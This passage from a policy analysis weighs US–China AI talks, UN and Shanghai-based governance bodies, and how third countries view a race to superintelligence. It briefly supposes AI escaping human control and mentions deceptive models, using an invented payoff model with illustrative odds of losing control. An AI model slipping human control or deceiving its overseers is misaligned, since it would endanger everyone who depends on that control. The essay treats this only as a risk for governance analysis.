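The next day he went further, saying at the White House that "President Xi and I agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He gave no details or date. He had reasons at home to sound careful. Growing technology outages had led him to replace the White House's cyber director, and voters from both parties had shown in the midterm elections that they opposed building data centres unchecked.

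The Chinese account does not confirm any guardrails. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), China's foreign ministry said Xi called for coordination on safety and Trump for cooperation on "super intelligence", but it mentioned no specific mechanism. Global Times, drawing on Xinhua, mentions none either. The safest reading is that Trump and Xi agreed in conversation that some safeguards would be good and left their officials to decide which ones.

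Reports that Trump rejected global rules are better supported, because VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes his speech to the Pacific leaders. In it, he called the technology "almost completely good" but said it had some bad elements and that "we have to be careful". He could consistently oppose worldwide regulation and still want an arrangement with China alone. It is much more doubtful that he would accept one that controlled American companies.

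The understanding on military AI is also less firm than some headlines suggested. Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", as quoted by Rediff, but VOA notes that no written statement released after the talks included this. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report from Centrum.cz, says the Chinese government stated that AI should stay under human control but named no limits on military systems. The report adds that Bessent left open whether a commander would have to approve every strike or could approve a whole operation once and let AI choose the targets.

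TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI to speed up its decisions so it can act faster than its enemies. Both armies would be tempted to reduce the human role to pressing a button. Liao thinks commanders will come to rely on AI recommendations in wartime unless the two countries define which decisions must stay with people. The Lima statement covers far fewer decisions, but both governments know what they promised in it.

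### After the November deadline

By early December there was no public sign that the two governments had held a separate meeting of the dialogue since September. They may have met privately, or may count the leaders' conversation as a meeting. When the Washington statements came out, The Korea Times wrote that the "next exchange" probably meant the Shenzhen summit. If so, Trump and Xi technically met their deadline, but an hour's conversation between them can't replace specialists comparing tests.

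The trade talks moved faster than the AI talks. The Board of Trade, which Trump and Xi agreed to create in May, first met by video on 13 November, and its working group on agriculture met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, according to *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (News, 2026). George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, said in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) that farm trade is relatively easy compared with AI and chips, and that both governments may want early results to build trust. The slow start to the AI talks is therefore only weak evidence that either side is reluctant.

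The G20 has not yet taken the matter further because its summit is due to take place in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump said that Xi planned to come, and Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov will lead Russia's delegation, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). On 4 December Trump said only that Russia and China would both have some kind of representation, according to myportal.gr's *Τραμπ*. The summit was never likely to produce general rules on AI. By July, Washington had cut back the summit's agenda and was treating it as a backdrop for another meeting between Trump and Xi, according to Patrick's *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (2026).

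If officials in Miami name the people who run the incident channel or say which events it covers, that would be a better sign of progress than another statement about human control. Such a statement would add nothing to what Xi and Trump have already said.

### Beijing's own institutions

China has meanwhile been building separate arrangements with much wider membership. Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 set out principles, including the equal right to develop AI, but created no institution or duties. In July 2024 the World AI Conference issued a Shanghai Declaration, whose signatories agreed to promote AI's development, keep it safe and improve the public's understanding of it. A Global AI Governance Action Plan followed in July 2025. Its 13 points range from infrastructure to norms for using AI, as Thome describes, and governments can follow all of them without limiting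 any model.

Beijing launched the World AI Cooperation Organization, headquartered in Shanghai, in July 2026. *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* (Ng and Chan, 2026) reports that its 29 founding members include Russia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan. Thome says little is known about how it will work. No Chinese official has publicly suggested that it will inspect laboratories or cap training runs. Its first activities will probably involve training, technical standards and the sale or gift of Chinese AI.

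Xi's offers at the launch support this interpretation. Besides the training places, he promised 30 countries access to a Chinese AI tool that gives early warning of dangerous weather. He also promised more cooperation with regional groups in Southeast Asia, Africa, Latin America and the Arab world. A government that worries about floods will find the weather tool more useful than a paper on deceptive models, and will have one more reason to side with China in negotiations over AI.

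### The UN route

Beijing says the UN should be at the centre of AI governance. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, whose first two meetings are planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel summarises evidence about AI's risks and benefits, somewhat as the UN's climate panel does for global warming, but it is not allowed to tell governments what to do. Neither the panel nor the Dialogue covers military AI. The Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had told the UN in September 2025 that his government rejected centralised global control of AI.

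Beijing has several reasons to prefer this route. Every country has one vote in the General Assembly, and most members are developing countries that care more about getting access to AI than about restraining it. In July 2024 the Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build their AI industries and skills. More than 140 governments sponsored it, including America's. The Security Council can impose binding measures, but China can veto any it dislikes.

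Part of the reason is historical. Developing countries provided many of the votes that gave Mao's government China's UN seat in 1971, and Chinese diplomats have depended on them ever since to block criticism of China's human rights record. The groups that coordinate chip restrictions, by contrast, target China. Xi told the Shanghai conference that AI "should not be a solo performance by any single country", and he could plausibly have meant only the United States.

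A sceptic would add that UN processes impose almost no obligations on Beijing. The panel can't demand data from DeepSeek, and a dialogue among more than 190 governments is unlikely to agree on a limit that China opposes. A government that sincerely feared losing control of AI might still support the panel, because a scientific consensus could persuade other governments of the danger, but it would also want faster action.

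Beijing's preference for the UN fits poorly with its private talks with Washington. China says all countries should have an equal voice, yet Trump talked about guardrails for "the two of us". If the two governments negotiated limits, members of the Shanghai organisation could fairly ask why nobody had consulted them. Chinese negotiators might then seek UN approval for the agreement, which would slow it down but make it harder for other countries to reject.

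### Pax Silica

The American-led alternative is Pax Silica, which Washington launched in late 2025 to secure the supply chains for AI. Its signatories include Japan, Britain, Australia, the Philippines, Israel and India. They cooperate on inputs such as chips and minerals but have not agreed on what AI may do. Chen sees the Shanghai organisation as China's response to Pax Silica.

The two groups compete for partners, so neither is a natural place to negotiate limits. Pax Silica could still matter to an agreement, because any plan to track chips from the factory would need cooperation from the countries that supply materials and equipment. Officials who had already mapped those supply chains could help inspectors follow them. But if Beijing sees Pax Silica as part of an effort to contain China, it would probably reject any inspection system developed from it.

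### Countries further behind

Trump described the United States and China as the only leading competitors, with China second, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Every other country would therefore have to live with a superintelligence built by someone else. In the invented model, a country with no chance of winning values an open race at −60 even if AI is perfectly controllable. If the country puts the chance of losing control at 20 per cent, it values the race at −88. A careful race that cut this chance to 5 per cent would be worth −67, and a ban that everyone kept would be worth 0.

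A third country should want limits on the race to superintelligence much more than measures to make that race safer. Nearly everything Washington and Beijing have discussed would only make it safer. In the worst case for such a country, the two would use their agreement to stop anyone else from catching up while they kept building superintelligence themselves.

Russia comes closest to this position. Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world, but Russia has few advanced chips and no model that rivals the best American or Chinese ones. It has joined the Shanghai organisation, which gives it access to Chinese technology but makes it more dependent on Beijing. Russia has thousands of nuclear warheads, so the United States and China can't ignore it. Moscow would probably want a seat in any negotiation on limits, and might demand concessions over sanctions or Ukraine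 in exchange for signing.

In Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Putin declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They agreed to discuss ways of reducing nuclear risks, but did not commit to reducing their arsenals. The newspaper's report on the declaration repeats China's usual objection to three-way arms control, that its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. China has also discussed the risks of AI, but so far it has not discussed limits on AI.

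India would have different objections. It never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it regards as discriminatory. An agreement between the United States and China that permanently reserved the most advanced AI for those two countries would remind Indian officials of that treaty. They would more easily accept a ban that applied equally to all countries, especially as India is a long way from building a superintelligence. But India wants to develop its own models and would resist chip controls that prevented this.

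India's and Russia's records are a reason to be cautious about predicting how they would vote. In late 2023 both opposed a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons that more than 150 countries supported, while China abstained. The resolution mainly asked the UN to collect governments' views. India said it preferred to discuss the subject in another forum, so it might still accept some limits. But its vote shows that a government that is behind in AI doesn't automatically welcome restraint.

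America's allies might hope to share in an American victory, but in the invented model they would gain less from it than America, so a smaller risk of losing control would lead them to prefer a ban. Suppose an ally values a safe American win at 20 and a Chinese one at −60, and is 90 per cent sure that the Americans will win. It would prefer a ban if it thought the chance of losing control was above about 6 per cent. America, with the same 90 per cent chance of winning, would want one only above 30 per cent. The ally would have little reason to encourage the race unless it feared China greatly or thought AI was very safe.

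Trump has given allies reason to doubt how much they would share. At the same press conference, he said his administration would not let American companies build data centres abroad, according to KJZZ. Countries that had counted on American computing power would have to buy it from data centres in the United States, on terms that Washington could change. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had told the Davos forum in January that countries like his should work together on AI to avoid having to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers".

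These middle powers could make an agreement stronger or weaker. Britain has one of the best government institutes for testing models, and Japan supplies equipment and chemicals that every maker of advanced chips needs. Middle powers could also offer a neutral place to compare tests or examine suspected violations. But a country outside the agreement could attract engineers and companies that wanted to escape it, as tax havens attract money. An agreement between the United States and China would gain time at first, since few other countries have enough chips to take advantage of it. It would need more members as better algorithms reduced the number of chips required.

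### Which outcomes each view would have predicted

China signed the Bletchley Declaration, announced the dialogue early and has kept raising human control with American presidents, as one would expect if fear of losing control made it a willing partner. But it also stayed out of the Seoul statement and has left limits out of every proposal it has made at the UN and in Shanghai, which one would not expect of a willing partner.

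The racing view easily explains the missing limits and the vague incident channel, since a racing government would avoid promises that exposed its progress. It explains Beijing's eagerness for talks less well. A racing China could use talks to gain time or collect information, but because it trails in AI, it would also benefit from showing its models to as few foreigners as possible. The view would be hardest to defend if Chinese officials agreed to the exchange of testing methods that Bessent described and then shared something valuable.

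Those who think Beijing mainly wants to spread AI through the economy would have expected the weather tool, the training places and the resolution on helping poorer countries. They could also have expected Beijing to find it easy to promise human control, because that promise does not threaten its plans for factories and hospitals. On this view, it is slightly surprising that Xi himself raised the subject in both Washington and Shenzhen, because trade and chips mattered more to those plans.

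The summits have not settled the argument over chips, because Beijing has kept talking without offering limits. Two days after the rule on remote access, Xi even went to the airport to welcome Trump to Shenzhen, which he had never done for a foreign leader. Cui Fan, an economist at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, told Global Times that Washington seemed to want the two countries to manage risks jointly while the United States kept its technological advantage. Beijing has gone along with this so far, at least where managing the risks requires no sacrifice.

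The deterrence theorists' prediction has been the least accurate. At these meetings, Chinese negotiators never publicly asked to see inside American laboratories or named anything they would not tolerate. On 20 November Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins", which is close to the belief that the theorists expect would make Beijing consider an attack. Global Times quoted the remark in an article about the improving mood between the two countries.
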